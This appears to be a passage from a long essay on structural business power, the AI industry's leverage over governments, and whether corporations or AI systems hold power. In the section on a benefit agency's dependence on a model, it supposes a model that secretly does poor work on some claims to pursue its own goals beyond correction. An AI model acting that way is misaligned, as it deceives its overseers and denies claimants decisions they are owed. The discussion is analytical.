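A government's false belief that firms will leave can last a long time. The government gives firms what they want and they stay, which seems to confirm that it was right. The opposite mistake is easier to discover, because a government that wrongly expects firms to stay will see them leave.

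To find out what officials had feared, Tasha Fairfield interviewed politicians, officials and business leaders about tax reform in Chile, Argentina and Bolivia for *Private Wealth and Public Revenue in Latin America* (2015). The interviews also covered proposals that governments had dropped. She counts structural power as a reason for a decision only if policymakers expected a tax to harm investment, whether or not it would have.

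In the late 2000s Chile taxed corporate profits at 17 per cent and Argentina at 35 per cent. Fairfield attributes much of this difference to instrumental power. Chilean business was well organized and had close ties to strong right-wing parties, so governments often left large tax increases off the agenda, mostly because they expected defeat in Congress. Argentine business was more divided and had weaker ties. Silence from business therefore does not prove structural power, because officials can anticipate lobbying as well as disinvestment.

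When Argentina's government raised export taxes on soybeans in 2008, world prices were so high that it had little reason to expect farmers to stop planting, and the farmers had few allies in government. They blocked roads for months until the Senate rejected the increase by a single vote. A business with structural power can usually get its way without that sort of effort.

The two kinds of power are easier to tell apart when only one of them changes. In the Netherlands, Shell, Unilever and other large companies lobbied for years against a tax on dividends without success. In 2017, Unilever decided to merge its British and Dutch parent companies and had to choose a single headquarters. A new coalition under Mark Rutte promised to abolish the tax, at a cost of nearly €2 billion a year, although no governing party had mentioned this in its election platform. Rutte said that companies would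 otherwise leave, but the government's economic forecasters expected no effect on employment.

Dutch prime minister Mark Rutte defended the tax cut for a year against strong public opposition. In October 2018, after British shareholders objected, Unilever dropped its plan to move its headquarters to Rotterdam, and Rutte soon abandoned the tax cut. Lobbying for it had gone on for a decade, but it worked only while Unilever had a choice of country. The Dutch Labour Party had also left the government in 2017 and the economy had recovered, but neither change explains why Rutte gave up when he did.

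### AI developers and their data centres

Companies that develop AI now make some of the largest investments in the world. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on data centres and chips, and planned to spend considerably more in 2026. This spending gives them power over governments only if officials want a policy that the companies dislike and hold back because they expect to lose the investment. The evidence of such power is stronger if officials adopt the policy once a company can no longer move its investment elsewhere.

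The Youngstown steel mills employed 3,500 people, while the Virginia legislature's audit commission estimated in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical data centre employs about 50 full time. But data centres can pay a lot of tax, and in one Virginia county they provided almost a third of local revenue. A county like that may come to fear offending the industry even though few of its voters work in it.

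A company has the most leverage before it builds. While it is choosing a site, several states may compete for it. Once it has built a data centre, it can't move it, so the state could raise taxes without losing the building. A company that foresees this will want guarantees in advance. Louisiana, for example, created a long-term sales tax exemption for data centres in 2024, and Meta announced a $10 billion project in the state that December. In August 2025 the state's regulators approved three gas power stations to supply it. These were large concessions, but Meta and the power company had asked for them, and the possibility that Meta would build elsewhere probably made their requests more persuasive.

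In the same month, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a data centre development that the developer valued at $3.6 billion. Residents had packed public meetings to object to its use of water and electricity. In his study of corporate governance in four countries, which Paster also discusses, Culpepper found that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", and Tucson fits this well. But the council's refusal did not stop the developer, which redesigned the project to use less water and pursued it outside the city.

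Texas usually competes hard for investment, but in June 2025 it passed a law under which new data centres and other very large users can have their electricity cut off during grid emergencies. In August 2026 it paused grid approvals for data centres. Measures like these are less risky for a state when many companies want to connect to its grid, because losing one does it little harm. The companies depend on Texas too, since they can't run data centres without electricity and may have to wait for it elsewhere. A pause also gives them less reason to leave than a refusal would, because they can still hope to connect later.

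A company can't always avoid safety rules for AI models by moving. In 2024 OpenAI warned that a California safety bill, SB 1047, could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, replied that the bill would apply to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but a year later he signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom may have worried about the state's AI industry, but the veto is a poor example of structural power because the companies had also lobbied heavily and he gave other reasons for it.

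The companies' instrumental power has clear limits too. In 2025 several of them supported a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI regulation. State officials and child safety groups campaigned against it, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

OpenAI's attempt to change its corporate structure came closer to testing the threat of exit directly. California's attorney general could have challenged the plan in court. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving the state if regulators blocked it, though the company said it had no plans to leave. In October the attorney general decided not to oppose the plan, after obtaining several concessions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that he had promised not to threaten to leave if the state sued. That promise may well have been sincere, but such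 a promise also reminds officials that the company could leave.

In all these cases, the power came from control of investment, and the companies would have had much the same power if they had been building aluminium smelters. Their AI models did not choose between Louisiana and some other state. But Lindblom and Block's argument would still hold if no human made the investment decisions. If a company let an AI system choose its sites, officials who set taxes according to what they expected the system to do would be under the same pressure as before. The company could presumably still overrule the system, as Unilever's shareholders overruled its managers.

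## Does power that nobody exercises have a holder?

Suppose a government cuts its tax on profits from 25 to 20 per cent because ministers fear that companies will otherwise invest abroad. A furniture maker with 60 employees and annual taxable profits of €2 million will save €100,000 a year. Its owner never asked for the cut, belongs to no business association and has never considered moving. The officials who forecast the cut's effects had never heard of him.

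It would be strange to say that the owner of one small firm had power over the government, and the same is true of the other small firms on the tax roll. Yet ministers gave way to something, and one could go through most of the tax roll without finding whose power it was.

### Power and luck

The political philosopher Brian Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness fits the furniture maker well. As Lukes and Haglund report, he defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as the increase in that probability if you try. We can use some invented figures to compare the furniture maker with a car manufacturer that employs 40,000 people.

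| Chance of the tax cut if... | Government that fears losing investment | Government that wants higher taxes |
|---|---|---|
| nobody campaigns | 90% | 5% |
| the furniture maker campaigns | 90% | 5% |
| the car manufacturer campaigns | 99% | 60% |

Both firms are equally lucky under the nervous government. The car manufacturer's decisiveness is only nine percentage points, but nobody's could be more than ten, because the cut was already very likely. Barry therefore measured power by how much opposition an actor could overcome if other people's preferences were less favourable. Under the hostile government, both firms lose their luck, and only the car manufacturer can do much to secure the cut.

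Dowding would call the furniture maker systematically lucky, since governments in capitalist countries regularly court investors. He counts beneficiaries as powerful, rather than merely lucky, only if they can respond when somebody challenges their interests. He also warns against a "blame fallacy", the assumption that if some people are powerless, other people must be stopping them. If the tax cut leads a town to close its library, the town's families lose it, but it doesn't follow that the furniture maker took it from them.

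### Having power without trying

Lukes and Haglund think this account of power is too narrow because it requires deliberate intervention. Investors can put people they have never heard of out of work, and not knowing about this effect doesn't put it beyond their power. An agent can also show power by doing nothing, as the United States did when it declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol on climate change. They count inaction if the agent could feasibly have acted and we could hold it responsible for not acting. They also deny that power must get its holder what he wants. The furniture maker might have preferred better roads to lower taxes. In that case, he wouldn't even be lucky by Barry's definition, although he would still be €100,000 better off.

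These corrections seem right about the car manufacturer. Ministers will watch where it builds its next engine plant, and it has power over them even if its managers think only about the price of land. But the corrections don't make the furniture maker powerful. In *Nobody to Shoot?* (2008), a dialogue between the political scientist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes, Lukes holds that agents have power only when they could act otherwise and, alone or with others, make a difference. The furniture maker could close his workshop tomorrow and the tax rate would stay the same.

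Barry (2002), in *Capitalists rule ok?*, has a better argument for attributing power to investors in general. We say that voters have power over politicians and that consumers have power over producers. A baker may stop selling stale bread purely for fear of losing customers, even though none has complained and the loss of any one of them would go unnoticed. Barry argues that any analysis that grants power to voters and consumers must also grant owners of capital power over governments.

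Accepting this and denying power to all three would mean saying that voters have no power over politicians, which few people would want to say. Dowding has an easier answer, since he allows that a majority may be powerful as a group while each member is only lucky. He titled a later reply to his commentators *Individually lucky, collectively powerful*.

That title describes the furniture maker rather well, but it leaves the power with an odd sort of holder. Investors as a whole are not a group agent, because they have no procedure for making decisions. Saying they have power over the government must mean that many firms could each withdraw a little investment and the withdrawals would add up. The firms hold this power between them, but none of them can decide to use it. A minister can negotiate with the car manufacturer, but nobody can negotiate on behalf of the thousands of smaller firms.

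### Power without the powerful

Hayward thinks we should stop looking for a powerful agent in cases like this. Her main example in the dialogue is American housing. From the New Deal until the early 1960s, the Federal Housing Administration insured mortgages on close to a third of new homes, but less than 2 per cent of these mortgages went to African Americans. It insured white buyers on condition that they bought in racially exclusive neighbourhoods, which gave them a financial interest in keeping those neighbourhoods exclusive. At that stage one could name the officials responsible. Decades later, a family can move to a suburb for its schools and low taxes without discriminating against anyone, but many such moves together still leave poor black residents with worse housing.

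Hayward argues that people made these arrangements and could change them, so anyone who studies power should criticize them as power, even when no powerful agent is responsible. For the tax cut, she would presumably point to the rules that let each country set its own rate while companies move freely between countries. In *On power and responsibility*, Hayward (2006) judges power relations by how far the people they affect can help reshape them. The arrangement does badly by that standard, because the families who lose their library can vote on their own country's taxes but not on its neighbours'.

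Lukes objects that this way of talking helps powerful people to blame "the system". After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the US defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. Meanwhile, a sheriff in Michigan sent supplies and rescuers even though his governor had pleaded with him to wait for formal requests. The sheriff's example suggests that officials sometimes have more choice than they admit, though it doesn't prove that Rumsfeld was free to send troops. The minister who cut the tax could likewise have left it at 25 per cent and found out how many companies actually moved.

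Hayward answers that limiting power to agents also lets people evade responsibility, because they can say that a harmful pattern is nobody's doing and leave it alone. She follows the philosopher Iris Young, who held that people can share a political responsibility to change a pattern they help to produce, even if none of them is at fault.

Much of this disagreement is about the word "power". Lukes accepts that structures limit people's freedom, and he sees no need to call them powerful in order to criticize them. In *A conversation on power and republicanism*, Haugaard and Pettit agree that many inequalities are unintended effects of social action but still matter morally. If power is a capacity that some entity has, then tax rules and zoning laws help explain who has it and who lacks it, but they don't hold it themselves. Hayward could probably accept this, because she calls structures sources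 of power and doesn't treat zoning laws as agents.

### Rule by nobody

A parent wants to know who closed the library. The librarian says the council cut her budget. The council lost a grant from the ministry, which had less money because of the tax cut. The minister relied on a forecast, the forecasters only estimated what companies would do, and the furniture maker never asked for anything.

In *Reflections on Violence*, Arendt (1969) described bureaucracy as "rule by Nobody", an intricate system of offices in which no one can be held responsible. She argued that if tyranny is government that doesn't have to answer for what it does, rule by Nobody must be the worst tyranny, because there is nobody left to ask. She added that rule by nobody is still rule. People have to live with the decisions even if they can't find anyone who made them.

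This might sound like power without a holder, but Arendt's own idea of power points the other way. She thought that power arises when people act together, and that a fully developed bureaucracy deprives everyone of it, officials included. On her view, then, people can be ruled while nobody has power. (She isn't entirely consistent, since the same essay mentions "the anonymous power of the administrators".)

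Arendt's description is probably too sweeping if "power" has its ordinary sense. The minister could restore the old tax rate, and the council could close something else, so several people in the chain had some power over the library. Arendt is more convincing about the parent's difficulty in finding anyone to argue with. The parent can complain to the minister, who will say that investors left her no choice, but the parent can't ask investors as a body whether that is true.

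### Two consequences for AI

If structural power needs no intention to influence anyone, an AI system could have it without seeking it, just as the car manufacturer had power over ministers without wanting it. Not wanting power would therefore be a poor reason to conclude that an AI system can't have it.

The car manufacturer did intend to build cars, though, and it chose where to build them. Lukes and Haglund drop the requirement that an agent intend a particular effect, but they still require an agent. *A Broad Definition of Agential Power* likewise holds that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily determine whether it occurs. So the argument supports attributing power to an AI system that has goals and can choose between courses of action, but not to one that has neither, however many people it affects.

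The other consequence weakens the case that AI systems hold power. Some structural power may have no single holder, as with the small investors, or no holder at all, as with Hayward's suburbs. If so, the fact that schools, hospitals and courts all relied on AI systems would show that they were dependent, but not that there was a new holder of power. A hospital can't run without electricity, but electricity has no power over the hospital. The electricity company may have some, because it can cut the supply or raise the price.

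### An agency that cannot do without a model

Suppose a public agency decides 200,000 benefit claims a year using an AI model that one company runs on its own servers. Most of the staff who used to decide claims have left, and those who remain could handle about 20,000 a year by hand. Moving to another supplier would take nine months. We can find out who gains power from this dependence by asking who could withdraw the service, and on what terms.

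The company could shut off access, raise its price, or substitute a version of the model that treats claims differently. How much power this gives it depends largely on the contract. If the company has to give only one month's notice, the agency would go eight months without a replacement. About 15,000 claims a month would go undecided, 120,000 in all, and the agency would probably pay a great deal to avoid that. If the company has to give a year's notice and keep its price fixed in the meantime, the agency could switch systems in time and would have much less to fear. The company also has less power if it gets most of its income from the agency.

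The company need not threaten anything. The agency's director might drop a plan to have outsiders inspect the model because she expects the company to object, much as the minister cut the tax because she expected companies to leave. But unlike the furniture maker, the company could respond on its own if the director went ahead. By Dowding's test it is powerful, not just lucky. (Whether that power belongs to the company itself or to its directors is the question about reduction again.)

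The model does most of the agency's work, but that alone doesn't give it power over the agency. If it refuses certain claims because the company trained it to, the refusals are part of the company's terms. If the company could replace it overnight with another model, the agency hardly depends on this particular model.

The answer would change if the model withheld work to pursue its own goals, and neither the company nor the agency could correct or replace it before the claims piled up. The model wouldn't have to refuse openly. It might do poor work on some claims without anyone noticing, much as Frederick the Great's officials kept their posts but let his decrees go unenforced. In that case the model itself would have power over the agency, and the company might be no more able than the agency to stop it.

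It is also possible that neither the developer nor the model has power over the agency. Suppose the developer has published the model and the agency runs a copy on its own computers. The agency still can't do without the model, and a serious fault might stop payments for weeks, but the developer can no longer withdraw it. Nobody decides whether a fault happens, so nobody can demand anything from the agency in return for preventing one. Somebody else may still be able to stop the agency from using the model, such as a court with the authority to order it. The court would then have power over the agency, though it neither built the model nor uses it.

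The test detects only power that comes from dependence. A model that decides claims might also have power over the claimants, who can't take their claims elsewhere. That depends on whether the decisions are the model's own or follow rules that the agency chose. The answer could be the same whether or not the agency could easily switch suppliers.

Now suppose ten companies offer suitable models and the agency can switch between them in a day, but can't go back to deciding claims by hand. No single company can demand much, because the agency would switch to another. Each of the ten is in roughly the furniture maker's position. It benefits from the agency's need for a model, and may benefit again if the government avoids taxing AI companies for fear of losing them all, but it couldn't bring about either result alone. If the ten companies formed a cartel with a common price and a committee to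 enforce it, they could decide together whether to withdraw, which investors in general have no way to do.

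## Are corporations already a kind of artificial intelligence?

A public agency that can't do without an AI company's model is in much the same position as a town that can't do without a steel mill. Some writers see a closer resemblance, between companies and AI systems themselves. They think a large corporation already is an artificial intelligence, made of people and paperwork rather than computer chips. If they are right, AI systems have held power for centuries, and we hardly need to argue from precedent.

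### From living machines to slow AIs

The comparison began with machines in general. Max Weber wrote in *Economy and Society* that a fully developed bureaucracy has the same advantages in speed, precision and continuity over other organizations that machinery has over making things by hand. In 1918 he called bureaucracy a living machine, in contrast to the lifeless machines in factories. He also thought it would work for almost anyone who gained control of it, so an occupying army would need to replace only the top officials. That makes a bureaucracy sound like a tool, which is hard to reconcile with his view that officials often prevail over the politicians above them.

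Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), described armies, laboratories and corporations as "machines of flesh and blood" in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He argued that when an organization uses people only as cogs, they are parts of a machine, whatever they are made of.

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) claims in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* that corporations are intelligent. He borrows a leading AI textbook's definition of an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. He argues that a corporation fits this definition, and that it also makes plans and solves problems in pursuit of its goals. It keeps some of its knowledge in databases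 and memos and most of it in its employees' heads, and it draws conclusions partly through set procedures. Kuipers doubts that corporations are conscious, and he leaves out tiny ones because he can't distinguish their agency from that of the people who set them up.

Two science fiction writers made the idea popular in December 2017. In *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross called corporations "very old, very slow" AIs. He thinks that whether they make cars or beer or sell life insurance, they share an unstated goal of bringing in revenue, because a company without money goes bust or gets bought. He compared them to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that turns all the metal in the solar system into paperclips because it has no other goal.

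Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, began with Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the Earth with strawberry fields. Chiang used to find it odd that such a clever machine would never consider whether this was a good idea. Then he realized that we already live among machines that lack this insight, and "we just call them corporations".

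Others have applied the comparison to governments and markets. David Runciman's *The Handover* (2023) is about states, corporations and AI. In the *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, a conversation about the book with the journalist Helen Lewis, Runciman points out that Hobbes called the state an automaton. He thinks states and corporations are like robots in that they outlive human beings and can carry out decisions on a scale no individual could.

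The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi compared large language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracies in a 2023 article for The Economist. All four condense more knowledge than any one person could hold. A company that makes car batteries, for example, doesn't need to understand lithium mining, because knowing the price of lithium is enough. Farrell's *Shoggoths amongst us* (2023) makes the comparison at greater length. *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig 2022) had already grouped markets and bureaucracies with computing machines because each reduces the world to narrow inputs, such as prices or the entries on a form, and then looks for patterns. DeLong's post *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025) adds corporations, professions and ideologies to the list of "slow-AI" systems,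 though he says they are not artificial intelligences in the sense that a neural network is.

### Three claims that travel together

The phrase "slow AI" can carry any of three claims:

- **The literal claim:** a corporation is an artificial agent, and an intelligent one.
- **The warning:** corporations show what happens when something powerful pursues one goal without limit.
- **The claim about motive:** technologists fear AI because they imagine it behaving like their own companies.

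Kuipers makes the literal claim but only partly accepts the warning, because he thinks a company can lawfully care about more than profit. Chiang focuses more on the warning and the claim about motive. He concedes that corporations "don't operate autonomously" and that the people who run them are presumably capable of insight, though he thinks capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. This is a large concession if "machines" is taken literally. Stross's talk gives the warning in the language of the literal claim. According to Boing Boing (2017), he shares Chiang's view of what the billionaires really fear.

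Farrell rejects the literal claim. He says that markets, bureaucracies and language models are neither intelligent nor "capable of making choices on their own behalf". Yet he thinks they can all be powerful, and that we can't easily reduce their tendencies to what particular people want. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay he co-wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute, says that neither the older institutions nor current AI systems have anything we could reasonably call intentionality.

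If that is right, the precedent counts against treating AI as a holder of power, because a language model would be no more an agent than a market is. But Farrell's argument is weak where it puts bureaucracies in the same class as markets. Unlike a market, a ministry can adopt a policy, and it can drop that policy after noticing that it has failed. His description also fits a model that completes text better than it fits an AI agent that works towards a goal over many steps.

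### Is the fear of AI only projection?

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander accepts much of the comparison. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), he calls corporations and future AI systems two kinds of non-human optimizer. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends offline, he says, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would likewise understand what people value and not care. This also answers Chiang's puzzle about insight, because the strawberry-picking AI might well ask whether its plan was a good idea and conclude that it was, since it would produce a great many strawberries.

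Alexander objects to Chiang's use of the resemblance to dismiss the danger. A fusion power plant would resemble a star, but nobody concludes from this that stars are the real fusion plants and that engineers will never build one.

He has two objections to the claim about motive. The first is that such stories are too easy to invent. One could equally claim that superstar physicists believe in black holes because they are projecting their own habit of taking resources from the rest of the university. The second is that the theory came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom at Oxford and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and technology billionaires took an interest only later.

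Several of Alexander's readers replied that he had missed the point, since Chiang was writing about capitalism and only using AI as a way into the subject. Chiang does say he worries far more about the concentration of power in Google, Facebook and Amazon than about superintelligence. But he also makes the argument Alexander attacks, which is that fears of superintelligence, though probably sincere, needn't reflect a real threat and arise because technologists can't see moderation as a virtue.

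That argument is not a reason to dismiss the danger. The strawberry picker could remind Musk of Tesla and still be dangerous. At most, Chiang gives us a reason to trust Musk's opinion less and look at the arguments directly. None of this weakens the warning about corporations, because it doesn't depend on what anyone thinks about AI.

### Do companies pursue a single goal?

The literal claim and the warning both depend on what companies are like. Kuipers concludes that many companies put profit first but don't have to, though it is often said that the law requires it. He quotes the Michigan court that decided *Dodge v. Ford* in 1919, which held that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled similarly against the founders of Craigslist, who had tried to protect their company's culture in ways that harmed eBay's interests as a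 shareholder. But Kuipers also cites legal scholars who think directors may consider employees, customers and the environment if they can justify this by the long-term interests of shareholders.

Stross suggests that competition might force companies to do what the law doesn't require. But a company only has to make enough money to survive, which can leave it plenty of room to do other things. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay draws on the economist Herbert Simon, who held that people usually settle for a good enough solution because they can't work out the best one.

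Yudkowsky objects to the comparison in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, partly because a company's employees have interests of their own. Even a tobacco company, he writes, consists of people who would balk at turning themselves into paperclips. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because she fears being sued personally. William Kirwan, the superintendent at Youngstown, spent two years trying to save the mills that U.S. Steel then closed.

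This weakens the warning more than the literal claim. People have many goals, often conflicting, and are still intelligent agents. The warning requires something that pursues one goal relentlessly, and Stross has trouble finding that in any one company. His most striking example is the car, but he admits that the car industry isn't a pure paperclip maximizer by itself. He has to add oil companies, road builders and insurers to get what he calls a "paperclip-maximizing ecosystem", which kills about 1.25 million people a year on the roads. That ecosystem has no board and never adopted a goal, so it looks more like Hayward's suburbs than like an agent.

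### How fast do companies decide?

Stross calls corporations "slow". Arbital explains that hiring more people doesn't help much because a company can do many things at once but can't think any one thing through faster than its employees can. Suppose a bank's clerks each need two hours to check a loan application. A thousand clerks can check a thousand applications in two hours, but each applicant still waits at least two hours for an answer. If five clerks have to check each application in turn, the answer takes at least ten hours, however many clerks the bank hires.

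A trading firm can buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second because its computers make the trades. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* counts an organization's information technology as part of the organization, which would make some firms very fast. But that speed comes from software, so such a firm is not an independent precedent for what software can do. In *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles agrees that corporations are more or less agents but sets aside their use of AI for roughly this reason.

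None of this refutes Kuipers, because a slow agent is still an agent. Speed matters more for what other people can do about an agent's power. When U.S. Steel announced that it would close the Youngstown mills, the unions had time to find lawyers and get a judge to restrain the company for a while. They could not have done so if the company had decided and acted within a second.

### How unified are they?

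Kuipers's main evidence that a large company is a distinct agent is that Apple got rid of its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Kuipers argues that this would have been impossible if Apple and Jobs had been the same agent. Strictly speaking, Jobs resigned, a few months after the board backed a decision to take away his job running the Macintosh division.

The example proves that Apple was distinct from Jobs, but not that it was an agent, because the other directors and the chief executive could have pushed him out together, much as villagers can drive out a neighbour. Kuipers anticipates this objection and says that the office politics was how the company decided, just as competition between neurons is part of how a brain decides. That may be so, but a brain also keeps its decisions roughly consistent with one another. Showing that Apple did the same would require evidence about many of its decisions,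 not only this one.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman without warning. Runciman remarked soon afterwards that it was "a bit like him being fired by ChatGPT". He meant that a board of only six people could remove the most famous man in the industry because the company's rules gave a majority of them that power. But the rules did not guarantee that the decision would last. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone.

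Large companies also struggle to use what they know. *The UFAI among us*, a forum post whose title refers to "unfriendly AI", describes corporations as rather poor AI designs because they pass information down a hierarchy well but up it badly. Yudkowsky imagines a paperclip maximizer that avoids this problem by running copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. This is a supposition about a future system, and copies with different information or instructions might also come into conflict. But if he is right, a future AI system would be the best example of a unified artificial agent, and existing companies would be a rough approximation to it.

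### Fifty thousand people against Kasparov

A group might also count as an intelligence if it thinks better than any of its members. In 1999 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played a game over the internet against a team that anyone could join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They discussed the position online, heard recommendations from a few strong young players, and chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months.

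The voting explains some of the result. Suppose 101 people vote independently between two moves, each with a 60 per cent chance of picking the better one. The majority will pick it about 98 per cent of the time. But if the better move is hard to see and each voter has only a 40 per cent chance of picking it, the majority will be right only about 2 per cent of the time. Voting therefore produces better choices than the members would make alone when most of them can judge the position, but worse ones when only a master can. The World Team partly avoided this problem by talking, since a player who found a good move that others had missed could try to persuade them.

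The test was not entirely fair, because Kasparov had the white pieces and could read the team's public discussions. He said he had never put as much effort into any other game. Most of the 50,000 would have lost to him quickly on their own, so the team played far above the level of its typical member, though not above that of the best individual in the world.

Arbital argues that in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have found the best Go player on its staff, but probably couldn't have played much better than that person. Boeing, by contrast, can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could, because thousands of people can work on separate parts and then fit them together. Bostrom distinguishes superintelligence that comes from speed, from the quality of thought, and from the number of minds at work. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* places corporations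 closest to the last of these, though well short of what Bostrom had in mind.

A company like Boeing can defensibly be called an artificial intelligence in the literal sense, as long as "intelligent" means able to solve hard problems in pursuit of goals.

### Too familiar, or too much like a machine

People have lived with corporations for so long that comparing AI to them can make AI seem easier to govern than it may be. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* predicts sentient machines but says the prospect is less frightening because we already share the world with corporations. It calls corporations sociopaths that have done great damage but have also been a great force for good.

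That reassurance depends on the checks on corporations. Arbital points out that a company has to deal with governments, rivals and a hostile public, all made up of people who think as fast as its managers. Courts can also punish those managers personally. An executive who had a competitor murdered would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to other people. An AI system might have no executive to deter, and it might act before anyone could respond. It might also be weak and easy to switch off, and we can't determine which from the history of company law.

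The comparison can mislead about companies too. Stross calls Tesla a "battery maximizer" and SpaceX a maximizer of payloads in orbit. Both descriptions leave out Elon Musk, who controls the two companies. Runciman thinks technology companies usually pass from their founders to more conventional managers, and he wonders whether Musk will be an exception and keep running his as "a personal fiefdom". If so, we would predict Tesla's next move more accurately by studying Musk than by asking what would produce the most batteries. Describing Tesla as a machine would then hide the fact that one person holds most of its power.

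### What is left for AI power

Someone who accepts the literal claim might argue that corporations are AIs, that corporations hold power, and that some AIs therefore hold power. The argument is valid, but it tells us nothing about computers. If the word "AI" covers General Motors, then the conclusion is true because of General Motors, and a sceptic about language models can accept it without changing her mind. To learn anything about software, we would still have to show that it resembles General Motors in whatever gives General Motors its power. (List treats group agents as a kind of AI system too, but he relies on the conditions for agency, not on the name.)

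The comparison is more useful for understanding how intelligence relates to power. Arbital holds that large companies are usually worse at strategy than their cleverest employee. Yet that employee has far less power than the company. Runciman says an inventor with a brilliant idea and no organization "will not take over anything but your shed". He thinks Amazon started from an idea about a century old, selling books by post, and that Jeff Bezos's talent was for building a company around it. Most of a company's power comes from its money, its staff, and the willingness of banks, suppliers and courts to deal with it.

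Companies make foolish mistakes and still hold power, so the foolish mistakes that skeptics often point to in AI systems don't rule out those systems holding power too. A system with goals of its own could have power over people without outthinking them if it controlled something they needed and nobody could easily take that control away. A system that could beat any human strategist might still have very little power if it had no money, no access to other computers, and nobody willing to carry out its plans.

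## Does the case for corporate agency carry over to AI systems?

There are two arguments for treating the power of companies such as General Motors as a precedent for AI systems. List argues that a company is an agent because it meets certain conditions, and that a computer system can meet the same ones. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues argue that companies became actors when other people had to deal with them as actors, and that some AI systems have now reached the same position. A system could meet List's conditions without people having to deal with it as an actor, or the reverse.

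### One kind of agency, three kinds of hardware

List relies on functionalism, the view that something is a belief or a goal because of the job it does, whatever it is made of. Neurons do this job in a person. Meetings, files and voting rules can do it in a company, and circuits may be able to do it in a computer.

He argues that we should treat an AI system, like a group, as an agent if we need to do so to explain its behaviour. Unlike Dennett, he treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, much as a driving licence is evidence that somebody can drive.

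The evidence that an AI system is an agent is sometimes weak. *Can AI systems have free will?* considers a chess computer. We could say that it wants to win and chooses the best move, but we could also describe it as a rule that assigns a next position to every position on the board. The second description is simpler and works equally well, so on the paper's account we shouldn't credit the computer with choices. A system too complex for any such description would be a better candidate for agency, but complexity isn't enough. The weather is also too complex for us to describe fully, and treating it as if it had desires doesn't help us understand it.

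List concedes that he has no counterpart to the voting theorem for AI systems, but thinks he doesn't need one. The theorem helps answer the suspicion that a company's judgments are nothing more than the judgments of its employees, on which they supervene. An AI system's designers, by contrast, only cause it to be as it is. If a designer changes her mind about everything the day after she releases a system, the system carries on as before, just as grown-up children do when their parents change their minds.

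That seems right, but it doesn't show that the AI system is an agent. For that, the system has to meet the conditions itself.

### Being treated as an actor

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues set aside whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. In their account, companies and states came to count as actors because other people were already negotiating with them, regulating them and holding them to account. They propose that an entity functions as an actor when others

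- have to arrange their own behaviour around what it does;
- treat its outputs as decisions that call for a response;
- cannot easily bypass or override it.

Their examples include a bank that freezes an account because fraud-detection software flagged it, and drivers who change their route because an app tells them to. They don't count markets as actors, because a market emerges from what many people do and no single entity makes its decisions. An AI system, by contrast, has boundaries and produces outputs we can trace to it.

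A traffic light seems to meet all three conditions. Drivers plan around it, they treat red as an order and can't override it, and its outputs are easy to identify. Yet the power over drivers belongs to the authority that installed it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that somebody fixed the light's timing in advance, whereas nobody's will fully explains what a machine-learning system decides. That difference is real, but it concerns where decisions come from, which is List's subject and isn't covered by the three conditions.

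It also matters who is trying to override the system. One of their own cases is the algorithm that the British government used to grade students in 2020, after the pandemic cancelled their final school exams. It marked down students from disadvantaged schools, who could do little about it individually. After a public outcry, the government dropped the algorithm and went back to teachers' assessments. Because ministers could abandon the algorithm, it looks like an instrument of their power, even though students couldn't escape it.

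The history of companies gives less support for treating AI systems as actors than it might appear to. People treated U.S. Steel as an actor by bargaining with it, and somebody bargained back on its behalf. When a fraud detector freezes a customer's account, the customer calls the bank rather than bargaining with the detector. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues write that AI systems have no voice to explain a failure, cannot promise reform, and have legitimacy that is "entirely derivative". By their own account, these systems lack much of what made it practical to treat companies as actors. An AI agent that can negotiate might come closer, though customers would still want to know whether the bank stood behind the agent's promises.

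So the functional test tends to count having effects as holding power. It may still be useful for noticing where power might be shifting. If a bank's staff can no longer say why it freezes accounts, and the bank can't operate without the software that freezes them, somebody should check whether the bank is still in control. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues describe their approach as a diagnostic frame, which fits this modest use. But they also call AI systems "power-wielding entities in their own right", which their test can't establish.

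### An AI agent at work

List's conditions are harder to meet. Suppose a shop asks an AI agent to find out why its website keeps losing orders and to fix the fault. The agent reads the code, guesses at a cause, changes a line and runs some tests. Two fail, so it tries something else.

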